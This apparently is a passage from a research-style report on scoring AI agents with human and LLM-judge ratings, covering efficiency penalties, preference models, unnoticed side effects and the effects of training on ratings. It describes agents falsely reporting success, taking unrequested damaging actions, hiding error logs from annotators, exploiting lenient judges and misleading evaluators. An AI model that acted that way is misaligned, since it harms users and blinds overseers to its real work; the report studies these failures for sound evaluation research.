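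The formula also gives higher scores to agents that fail quickly. If the agent in this example used 10 steps on failed tasks instead of 25, its score would rise from 0.10 to 0.16. This increase is reasonable if the agent stops early and admits that it cannot do the task, but the agent would get the same increase if it stopped early and falsely reported success.

### RideWay: comparing successful runs

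A success gate allows only runs that completed the task to earn credit for efficiency or be compared on it, so an agent gets no credit for failing quickly. *RideWay*, a benchmark from the ride-hailing company Didi, uses a gate for both credit and comparisons.

The benchmark has 58 tasks in Chinese, such as booking a ride to a restaurant or planning several stops before a flight. The agent talks to a customer simulated by GPT-4.1 and has 26 tools for jobs such as finding places, estimating journeys and booking rides. The researchers ran 24 models three times on each task.

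Three other language models decided which runs passed. Each model judged every run three times, and its majority verdict counted as its vote. A run passed if at least two of the three models approved it. A person who checked 75 of the runs agreed with the panel on 90.7% of them (kappa 0.81). The panel had passed two runs that the person considered failures and failed five that the person considered successes. All seven runs came from the weaker half of the models.

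To set a fair standard for each task, annotators took the agent's place. They used the same tools and talked to the same simulated customer, and the researchers recorded the median number of tool calls and messages. Only effort above those medians counts as extra:

extra calls = max(0, agent's calls − median human calls)

extra messages = max(0, agent's messages − median human messages)

The researchers then used human votes to decide how much extra effort should cost. Annotators compared pairs of successful runs on the same task and chose the more efficient one, without seeing the counts. The model gives each run a cost,

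C = a × (extra calls) + b × (extra messages)

and predicts that annotators will prefer run *i* to run *j* with probability

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Cⱼ − Cᵢ))

The run with the lower cost is therefore more likely to win. From 320 votes on 44 tasks, the researchers estimated *a* as 0.1235 and *b* as 0.2448. If one run has one extra message, the other has about a 56% chance of winning. If the difference is one extra tool call, the chance is about 53%.

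The final score, called Efficiency Utility, is e^−C for a successful run and zero for a failed one. It can be written as

U = success × 0.8838^(extra calls) × 0.7829^(extra messages)

where success is 1 or 0. One extra message lowers the score about as much as two extra tool calls. The ratio of the two penalties, *b*/*a*, is about 2, with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96.

The paper describes three successful but inefficient runs. Their scores follow from the formula.

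| Task | Extra calls | Extra messages | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to a McDonald's | 18 | 0 | Searched for wrong places before using the destination it had been given, and retried bookings | 0.108 |
| Airport pickup | 1 | 7 | Asked for the same address three times after the user had said to handle it | 0.159 |
| Three errands, then the airport | 4 | 6 | Asked again for a flight number, then cancelled and rebooked the first ride | 0.140 |

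For the last run, the calculation is 0.8838⁴ × 0.7829⁶ ≈ 0.140. The McDonald's run scores lowest even though the agent sent no extra messages. If its 18 background calls took only a few seconds in total, the user might not have minded them, but the formula doesn't include elapsed time.

The gate also means that an agent's average score depends heavily on how often it succeeds. The paper highlights MiMo v2.5 Pro, which had the highest success rate of the 24 models but ranked tenth on efficiency. However, the success ranking covers all 58 tasks, while the efficiency ranking covers only 14, on which MiMo tied for seventh in success.

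GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and Claude Opus 4.6 make a better comparison. Both succeeded in 88.1% of attempts on the same 14 tasks, but the average score of successful runs was 0.80 for GPT-5.5 and 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How well the score predicts votes

The researchers tested the formula on 80 further votes from those 14 tasks, which they had not used to estimate the penalties. Annotators named a winner in 75 pairs.

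| Pairs of runs | Number | Score predicts the winner |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a winner | 75 | 78.7% |
| Different numbers of extra messages | 53 | 90.6% |
| Difference of 1 to 3 messages | 12 | 58.3% |
| Difference of more than 3 messages | 41 | 100% |
| Differ only in tool calls | 22 | 50.0% |

The score works very well when one agent sends many more unnecessary messages than the other. When the difference is small, it does little better than chance, although 12 pairs are too few for a reliable estimate.

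Simpler rules did about as well as the fitted score. Counting extra tool calls and messages equally predicted 77.3% of the winners, one pair fewer than the fitted score. Choosing the run with fewer extra messages, and using tool calls only to break ties, predicted 80.0%, one pair more. The test supports penalising extra messages, but it can't show that they should count twice as much as tool calls.

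In the 23 test-set pairs where the runs differed only in tool calls, annotators chose the run with fewer calls 11 times and the run with more calls 11 times, and one pair had no winner. A second annotator judged the same pairs without seeing the first verdicts and agreed on 78.3% of them (kappa 0.66), which suggests that the annotators were not guessing. The score matched the two annotators on only 52.2% and 60.9% of the pairs. The annotators probably noticed something about the extra calls that a count leaves out. They agreed on all 17 pairs that differed in messages.

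### Waste or verification?

An extra tool call may repeat a search when the agent already has the answer, or it may prevent a mistake. In the McDonald's task, the user had already given the destination, so the agent gained nothing by guessing at places. But an agent that checks travel times from several pickup points before booking may save the passenger from a bad choice.

The researchers looked at all 11 tool-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the run with more calls, and concluded that the extra calls served mainly to verify or preserve what the user wanted. In a sightseeing task, for example, the annotator preferred a run with 28 calls to one with 20, and 18 of the 28 calls checked travel times between stops.

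This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it after they knew which run had won. They didn't examine the other 11 pairs in the same way, so the losing runs may have included useful checks too.

One of the 11 cases also raises doubts about the success gate. A user had asked for a male driver and a no-smoking ride, then changed the time. One agent made ten calls and applied these preferences to the new bookings. The other made five calls and left the preferences out, yet the panel had passed its run. The annotator chose the ten-call run, perhaps because it was more correct rather than more efficient.

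Step counts raise the same difficulty. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) argues that in many web tasks, the shortest runs come from agents that pick the most prominent option, while longer runs often come from agents that explore further and weigh trade-offs. Its step counts exclude misclicks and other recovery steps, so a long run in its data is more likely to reflect deliberate work than a long run in OSWorld-Human, where an agent could be stuck in a loop for dozens of steps.

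RideWay's penalties may not apply elsewhere. They come from one service in one language, and the final test used only 80 votes, mostly from one annotator. The annotators were employees or interns who read conversations with a simulated customer, so nobody in the study had to answer the repeated questions or wait for a car. They judged only efficiency, so their votes can help decide how heavily to penalize calls relative to messages, but not how to weigh efficiency against safety or politeness.

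### When users want to be interrupted

In RideWay, extra messages were often questions the user had already answered. Users may welcome questions that give them a real choice. In *Morae* (2025), ten blind or low-vision people tried an agent that pauses when the user has several options. All ten preferred it to two other agents, although the pauses made tasks take longer. They gave it an average rating of 6.80 for satisfaction with their choices. One participant was comfortable with an agent that worked alone but wanted users to be able to set how often it paused.

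If RideWay's penalty applied to this agent, three useful questions above the human median would reduce its score to 0.7829³, or about 0.48. Penalizing only questions above the median gives the agent some protection, because people doing the same task would also ask necessary questions. But a fixed median can't suit both users who want to make every choice and users who want to make none.

An agent can also take up a user's time without sending any messages. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) discusses CowPilot, a web agent that users could interrupt and correct. Their interventions were short, at 13.8 and 23.9 seconds, but users had to watch the agent continuously to know when to step in. Users gave an average rating of 4.05, which the researchers describe as neutral, when asked if they had finished faster than they would have alone. The score was 5.25 with another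 version, PlowPilot, and users were more satisfied when they didn't have to monitor the agent continuously.

Watching a full recording is like monitoring the agent as it works, so a slow run is tedious for the annotator. The actual user might have been doing something else in the meantime. Annotators may therefore give elapsed time too much weight when a task can run unattended.

### When the faster choice is the worse one

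A quick run may also owe its speed to a poor decision. Researchers who study learning from preferences use two main models of how people judge short clips of behaviour. Under the return model, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under the regret model, they prefer the clip in which the agent's decisions came closer to the best available. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the second model. If chance plays no part, a clip's regret is

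regret = V(start) − [return + V(end)]

Here *V* is the highest total reward the agent could still obtain from that point.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The return model predicts an even split of votes, while the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance of winning.

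The researchers tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The regret model predicted these choices slightly better, giving them a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the return model and 50% for guessing.

When two clips are the same length, adding two points to the reward for every step raises both returns equally, so the return model's predicted vote doesn't change. Votes on such clips therefore can't show whether each step should subtract a point or add one, even though an agent that gained a point for every step would do best by never reaching its goal.

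Most training methods nevertheless assume the return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that this assumption need not do much harm even when people judge by regret. If the learned scores were perfectly accurate, they would still lead the agent to the best actions. Errors in the scores can cause problems, which the researchers found a way to reduce.

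The return and regret models make identical predictions for runs that start in the same state and reach a true end, if chance plays no part. They can differ when a recording stops early or an agent gets lucky. Suppose a correct booking earns ten points and each tool call subtracts one. An agent that makes three checks always books correctly and scores seven. An agent that guesses has a 60% chance of being right, so it scores six on average. When the guess is right, that run scores ten, and the return model predicts a 95% chance that a rater will prefer it to the careful run. The regret model compares the agents' decisions instead, and predicts a 73% chance that the rater will prefer the careful run.

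But even the regret model can favour a dangerous shortcut, because it assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and another takes a longer road far from it. Both arrive safely. An annotator who assumes perfect driving should prefer the cliff road because it is quicker. But an agent trained on that choice may drive imperfectly and go over the edge, so it is better to reward the slower run.

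Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with two cliffs, using computer-generated preferences. They made the agent act at random some of the time and varied how much randomness the simulated annotator expected. At a randomness setting of 0.5, the agent's average return was −8.45 when the annotator expected perfect behaviour and −7.36 when it expected the true level. But at a setting of 0.1, the return was higher when the annotator expected perfection (3.11) than when it expected the true level (1.47). A perfect agent's return was 7.92 when the annotator expected perfection but only 3.47 when it expected a setting of 0.5.

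People's expectations can also affect how they vote. In a second study, participants compared pairs of videos of legal driving in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Participants who had first watched the car crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had first watched it drive well (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video.

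A computer agent takes a risk if it deletes a folder without checking for a backup, even if the folder turns out to be unneeded. A slower agent checks first and then deletes the same folder. Both leave the computer in the same state, so the faster, riskier agent wins under the BackBench tiebreaker.

The wording of the question may affect whether annotators notice the risk. Of the two wordings in the BackBench instructions, "should have been done" is more likely than "performed better" to make annotators judge the decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested a stronger intervention by training people to judge clips by either return or regret and then asking them a question worded to match. The results only partly supported the hypothesis that this would produce better reward functions. Votes from people trained to use return led to comparatively poor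 performance, even when the learning method also assumed return.

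## Side effects: damage the annotator may not see

Suppose the planning meeting repeats every week. Both agents withdraw all six invitations for Thursday, but the faster agent does so by cancelling the whole series. If both recordings end on Thursday's calendar page, they show the same empty slot. Annotators will probably prefer the faster run, even though it leaves the user to restore every later meeting and explain the mistake to six colleagues.

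### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change the agent made that the task did not call for and the user would not want. Withdrawing Thursday's invitations changes six calendars, but it is not a side effect because the task calls for it. Correcting a typo in the meeting's title is usually not one either, since few users would object to it even though it goes beyond the task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter definition that a program can check. For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has authorised. Any other change the agent makes, apart from routine bookkeeping, counts as "collateral damage". The definition depends on whether a change was authorised, not on whether it was harmful. If a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the comment counts as damage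 even if the support team finds it useful.

Both definitions cover only changes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as an unrequested call to an airport, from data overreach, such as reading a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Reading bank activity changes nothing, so it isn't a side effect under either definition. Users may still object to it, so annotators need a separate question about data overreach.

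*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into three types, which also differ in how much work they take to fix.

| Type | What happened | Typical recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The run did not achieve the core action or target | Start again |
| Bad side effect | The run achieved the goal, but an unrequested action created cost, risk, exposure or cleanup | Reverse an external action, coordinate with other people, or spend substantial effort undoing it |
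| Misunderstanding | The run was coherent but misread a detail or constraint, without external harm | Make a small correction |

Cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user asked to cancel one is a bad side effect. Cancelling the right meeting but filing the user's private notes in the wrong folder is a misunderstanding.

Cancelling Friday's meeting instead of Thursday's is harder to classify. It is a critical mistake because Thursday's meeting is still on, but it also removes a meeting that people expected to attend. The single label would not record this damage, because "bad side effect" applies only to runs that achieved their goal. When both agents fail, an annotator should prefer the one that did no harm, so comparison tasks need separate questions about success and side effects.

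Necessary disruption is also easy to confuse with side effects. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a website that has stopped responding, and the agent restarts the web server, which disconnects every visitor for 20 seconds. If only a restart could fix the site, the interruption was part of the repair, even though a literal reading of the table makes it a bad side effect because it was harmful and the user did not request it. The interruption was a side effect if a less disruptive repair would have worked. If the agent restarts the whole machine and interrupts an unrelated database, that is a side effect too. If a restart would destroy unsaved work, the user would probably want to decide first, even if no other repair existed.

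To judge a side effect, annotators can ask whether the agent could have done the job without it and whether the user would have agreed to it. Having two runs helps with the first question. If one agent restarted the server to fix a site and the other fixed it without a restart, the interruption was avoidable. If both agents restarted the server, the comparison doesn't show whether they needed to.

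### How often side effects occur, and why they are easy to miss

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in about half of those it made one that was visible outside the workspace.

Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit that description. The benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking which email the user meant, even if the agent guesses correctly. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of runs that achieved the goal also made an unauthorised change. If runs were independent, about 8% of pairs of successful runs would contain exactly one run with an unauthorised change.

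The tasks contain deliberate traps, so the rate in everyday work could be lower. But test prompts can also make agents look more careful than they are. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared matched scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code went beyond its task 17.1% of the time without the statement and never with it. Everyday requests rarely include such a statement.

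Annotators can miss side effects for several reasons:

- **The change is off screen.** Moving a meeting to 11 a.m. can send new invitations to outside partners while the recording shows only the user's calendar.
- **The change comes late in a long run.** By step 150, an annotator may have seen the requested result and stopped watching closely.
- **The change appears only in a file or permission.** A shared folder looks the same on screen after an agent makes it public, unless someone opens its settings.
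- **The change looks like diligence.** *Overeager Coding Agents* includes agents that wipe an old backup of login credentials, which a viewer could mistake for good housekeeping.

Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common when the target was linked to other items. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, they occurred in 22.1% of runs involving structures such as a recurring series and 21.0% of runs with related items in several tools, but in 9.4% of runs with an isolated target. An annotator watching one window is unlikely to see what happened to the linked items.

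Automated checks can also miss side effects. The scripts in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check only that the requested result exists, so an agent that also creates a duplicate record still passes. The researchers therefore audited the agents' requests separately. On tasks that asked only for information, they found unrequested changes in 9 of 465 runs by one agent and 2 of 466 by another.

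### Do people notice unwanted actions?

User studies suggest that people watching an agent often follow its actions without checking the rest of the page. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. The websites contained manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants reported not noticing the manipulation in 66% of cases when watching the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. One participant remarked that the agent had clicked an item and added, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

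Watching Operator still helped people avoid more of the manipulations, partly because they stopped the run when something looked unexpected. Avoidance rose for ten of the 16 designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. An annotator who sees a recording of a finished run can't prevent anything, so noticing the manipulation matters more.

Short actions are especially easy to miss. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) found that many participants missed quick, subtle actions, such as adding items to a cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done.

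People can also be confident when they miss something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, but the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

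A recent visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, annotators who have just judged several harmless runs may be less alert to a rare damaging one.

A sensible-looking process can also lead people to accept a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged web agents' finished answers using three kinds of summary. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between summaries,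 so the formats may not account for the whole gap.

Dissanayake and colleagues and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied wrong results rather than side effects. Their participants could check the work against a stated request, but a request rarely lists everything an agent should leave alone, so side effects may be even harder to find than wrong results. None of these four user studies directly tested the problem by putting a known side effect into one of two recordings and measuring how often people still preferred that run.

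### AgentHorizon: runs that look finished

AgentHorizon tests whether LLM judges can spot a mismatch between an instruction and a long computer run. Professional annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions. In one example, the instruction is to create a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone coherently carrying out a different request, drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the finished logo.

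After review, the benchmark had 523 correct matches and 850 mismatches, for a total of 1,373 items. The mismatches included 232 bad side effects. The median run had 121 steps and the longest had 358.

Lù and colleagues had three other models judge each item eight times to find the harder ones. They put an item in the harder set if at most 18 of its 24 verdicts were correct. Excluding items reserved for development, about 52% of the side effects were in the harder set, compared with 48% of the misunderstandings and 20% of the critical mistakes.

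The best judge on the harder set was GPT-5.5, which could search the run and open individual screenshots. It rejected 28.2% of the correct runs and accepted 10.0% of the mismatched ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Claude Opus 4.7, another strong judge, scored 76.0%. It judged one 195-step run a success even though the recording showed someone publishing unrequested changelog content (notes telling users what has changed in a product). It also accepted a run that ended with a project update in an organisation-wide chat channel, but GPT-5.5 rejected that run.

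The judges were especially poor at naming side effects. GPT-5.5 both rejected the run and chose the correct failure type for only 24.1% of side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes and 72.9% of misunderstandings. The other judges that used tools did so for at most 12.1% of side effects.

But GPT-5.5 still rejected many of the other three quarters. It accepted about 30 mismatched runs in the harder set, so it must have rejected at least 72% of the set's 107 side effects. In many cases it evidently recognised a failure but gave it the wrong label. That may be enough to filter out bad runs, but a developer could not use the labels to measure how often an agent causes damage.

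In another test, Qwen 3.6 27B did no better than guessing when it saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, with a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. When it saw the full run but no instruction, it called about 99% of both matched and mismatched runs successful.

AgentHorizon tests LLM judges, so it does not measure how often human annotators would accept the same runs. The researchers also did not measure agreement between independent human reviewers. The review process does suggest that such runs are hard for people to check. The recordings averaged about 12 minutes, but the company that supplied them reported more than three hours of review for each. Even then, the researchers removed 327 of the 850 supposedly correct matches because reviewers could not resolve their concerns about them.

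### AgentRewardBench: a separate question about side effects

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) examined real agent errors, which are messier than swapped instructions, in 1,302 runs by four web agents. Six experts reviewed screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and answered separate questions about whether each run succeeded, had side effects or got stuck in a loop. A run in which the agent bought the requested product and several irrelevant ones would be marked for side effects whether or not it was judged successful.

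The question was whether the agent took unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects". This wording covers risks as well as actual damage. One annotator might answer yes if an agent opened a delete menu and then closed it, while another might answer yes only if the agent deleted something.

A second annotator checked one agent's runs on one set of tasks and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time. The researchers published no agreement figure for side effects, and high agreement on success doesn't show that experts recognise damage consistently. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a second labelling of 50 samples gave a kappa of 0.73, which suggests that annotators can agree well when the scope of a task is well defined.

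LLM judges answered the same side-effect question poorly. They found 31.9% to 91.7% of the runs that experts had marked as having side effects (recall), and 6.6% to 14.1% of the runs they flagged matched the experts' labels (precision). The published recall figures imply that about 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects, so a judge that flagged every run would have a precision of about 6.5%.

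One version of GPT-4o found about 66 of the 72 runs, but it flagged roughly 860 in total. The most precise judge, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flagged about 227 and found 32, which gives a kappa of about 0.13 with the experts. These judges are far behind current models. Besides the list of actions and the agent's reasoning, they saw at most the final page, so they had little direct evidence of changes made along the way.

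### Weighted sum or veto?

An annotator who notices a side effect still has to decide how much it matters. Suppose a user asks two agents to send a client one report from a shared folder. Agent A finishes in two minutes and adds a helpful summary, but makes the whole folder public, including other clients' contracts. Agent B takes five minutes, writes no summary and shares only the report.

A weighted sum gives each criterion a score and adds them up according to their importance. The scores and weights here are invented.

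| Criterion | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 50% | 10 | 8 |
| Speed | 30% | 9 | 5 |
| Avoiding side effects | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 7.7 | 7.5 |

Agent A wins despite exposing the contracts, but agent B would win if the weight on side effects rose above about 22% and the other weights shrank in proportion. A small change in that weight therefore reverses the result, and the researchers may have chosen it without severe damage in mind. The scale also stops at zero, so exposing three contracts scores the same as exposing 3,000.

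Adding criteria makes the problem worse. If an annotator scored the eight BackBench criteria from 1 to 5 and weighted them equally, the worst side harm would lower a run's total by four points, and a one-point advantage on each of five other criteria would outweigh it. With the fitted weights from the plan study, where the side-harms coefficient was not significant, a two-point advantage in speed would be enough.

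With a veto, a run that causes severe damage loses to any run that doesn't, even if the damaging run is faster or more complete. Li and colleagues formally define good recovery in a similar way, as the recovery people most prefer among those that leave the computer in a safe state. But their instructions to annotators list side harms as one of eight criteria.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use both approaches in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their LLM judge gives each run a pass or fail for its outcome and a separate score for how well the agent worked. A run that buys an unrequested warranty almost always fails on outcome, but its work score drops only in proportion to the seriousness of the error. Suppose a run earns all ten points on its original criteria, then gets zero out of three on a criterion the judge adds for the warranty. Its work score is 10/13,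 or about 0.77, but it still fails on outcome.

The judge looks for side effects in a separate pass because criteria written before a run cannot list everything that might go wrong. The researchers assume, reasonably, that users would not forgive an unwanted purchase.

The rule for scoring successful runs with unauthorised changes can change which agent looks best. The table compares full, half and no credit for these runs, using results from *Task Success Is Not Enough*.

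| Model | Full credit | Half credit | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 86.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 79.1% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 84.9% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 83.4% | 81.1% |

Of the 11 models, Qwen 3.5 Plus falls from third to last under a veto, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from joint last to fifth. But this veto is too strict for most purposes. The benchmark doesn't measure severity, and in 27 of the 46 runs where Qwen loses credit, it acted on an ambiguous request without asking.

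A veto on every unrequested change would also favour an agent that did nothing over one that completed the task but left a temporary file behind. It is better to reserve the veto for damage that the user cannot easily reverse, that affects other people or that exposes private information. Annotators can weigh smaller side effects against the rest of the run. They will sometimes disagree about which damage is severe, but they can base the discussion on the recovery effort in AgentHorizon's three types.

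A veto also works only when annotators see the damage, which is a reason to show them a list of changes. If too few of them notice that agent A made the folder public, A can still win most of the votes, just as a failed run can.

Even a perfectly applied veto may barely affect an agent's ranking. Suppose agent A is compared with agent B, which never causes damage. Agent A causes severe damage in 4% of its runs and loses all of those comparisons, but wins 65% of the others. It still wins 62.4% overall, and its lead falls only from about 108 rating points to 88. Whether users should accept that 4% risk depends on how serious the damage would be for them, so developers need to report the rate of severe side effects separately from the ranking.

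## What agents learn when they are trained on these ratings

A misleading ranking mainly affects the people who use it to choose an agent. But developers also train agents on the same votes, so if annotators make the same mistake often enough, agents can learn the behavior that the mistake rewards.

### From votes to habits

Suppose annotators usually pick quick runs with confident reports, like the 20-second run that left all six invitations to Thursday's meeting open. A reward model trained on their votes learns to score such runs highly. The agent then attempts each new task several times. The reward model scores these attempts without anyone checking whether invitations are still open, and training makes the actions in the best-scoring attempts more likely.

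A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and use the reward model only to choose among its attempts or plans. A preference-trained scorer improved results on BackBench this way. Used like this, the reward model can only select tricks that the agent already tries. Training is riskier because a rewarded trick becomes more common and earns more rewards in the next round, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

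Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which tricks a model learns first in training. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with an LLM judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accepted answers that contained no mathematics. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied its share of the model's attempts by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind. In all 12 of the main experiments where the model began to exploit the judge, the kind with the highest product spread first. The kind with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only six of them.

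The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares each attempt with the others in a group of eight, and if the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted attempt gets a boost of

√[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

If the judge accepts six of the eight attempts, each accepted attempt gets a boost of 0.54. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets a boost of 2.47. A false success therefore influences training most on tasks that the agent can rarely complete honestly.

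The researchers had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training data because the model almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses). Advani's customer-service tests showed that computer agents produce false reports even without planted examples.

### When annotators see only part of a run

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training an agent on people's ratings, when annotators can't fully see the runs they judge. It assumes that an annotator considers every explanation that fits the visible evidence and averages the run's value under each one, weighted by how likely that explanation seems.

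Each run then has a true value and an apparent value. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is the run's overestimation error, and if it is lower, the difference is its underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a trained agent can differ from the best possible agent:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained agent has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to annotators.
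- **Overjustification:** the trained agent has a lower average underestimation error, but its true value is also lower. It gives up some real performance to make its work look as good as it is.

An agent meets the first definition if training has led it to behave in ways that give annotators a false impression and earn higher ratings, whether or not the agent intends to deceive them.

The main theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a display that always shows the same thing for the same state of the computer. Under these conditions, if no behaviour both looks best and is best, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

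In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. Annotators see only a log, and the agent can either record any errors there or add a command that discards error messages.

Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the agent hides it. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows the drivers but has no record of CUDA, the annotator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), so the run appears to be worth the average, −2.

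| Behaviour | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and discard errors | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.0 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

Logging errors is actually the best behaviour, but training on the annotator's choices favours discarding the errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation error is 1.5 points.

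Annotators would have to be very suspicious to remove the incentive to hide failures. If an annotator thinks there is a chance *h* that a silent log hides a failure, the log's expected value to the annotator is 1 − 6*h*. A logged failure is worth −4, so the annotator prefers the silent log whenever *h* is below 5/6, or about 83%.

Too much suspicion from the annotator causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. If the annotator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely error is worth −2.5, so it looks better than stopping or discarding errors. Training therefore favours an installation that will probably fail, whose only advantage is to show that the agent has nothing to hide. For the same reason,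 an agent might learn to repeat a test in front of the annotator even though the test had already passed.

Lang and colleagues confirmed the 5/6 threshold in small simulations with artificial annotators, but real annotators are less consistent and may learn from experience. Someone who had caught this agent discarding errors would interpret the next log that showed no errors differently. In the theory, an annotator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would not be misled on average.

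*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that these failures arise when the reward model's input is the whole run and the person has seen only part of it. In the CUDA example, the input includes the command that discards errors, so the reward model learns from the ratings to score a failure with this command higher than a failure without it.

### Did people accept more wrong answers after training?

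*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect with real evaluators, using question-answering and programming tasks. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now far out of date.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, ten students experienced in Python could write and run their own tests and had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Each evaluator judged one output at a time instead of comparing two.

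The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments and the other using votes from Chatbot Arena. In a pilot study of the programming task, people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers based the training reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
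|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs. The programming evaluators were at least as careful with the trained model's work, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

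After training, the model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong programs more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the original and trained models both wrote incorrect programs for the same problem. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but only the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests.

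Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute the question-answering results. They found that the training code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding convincing. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

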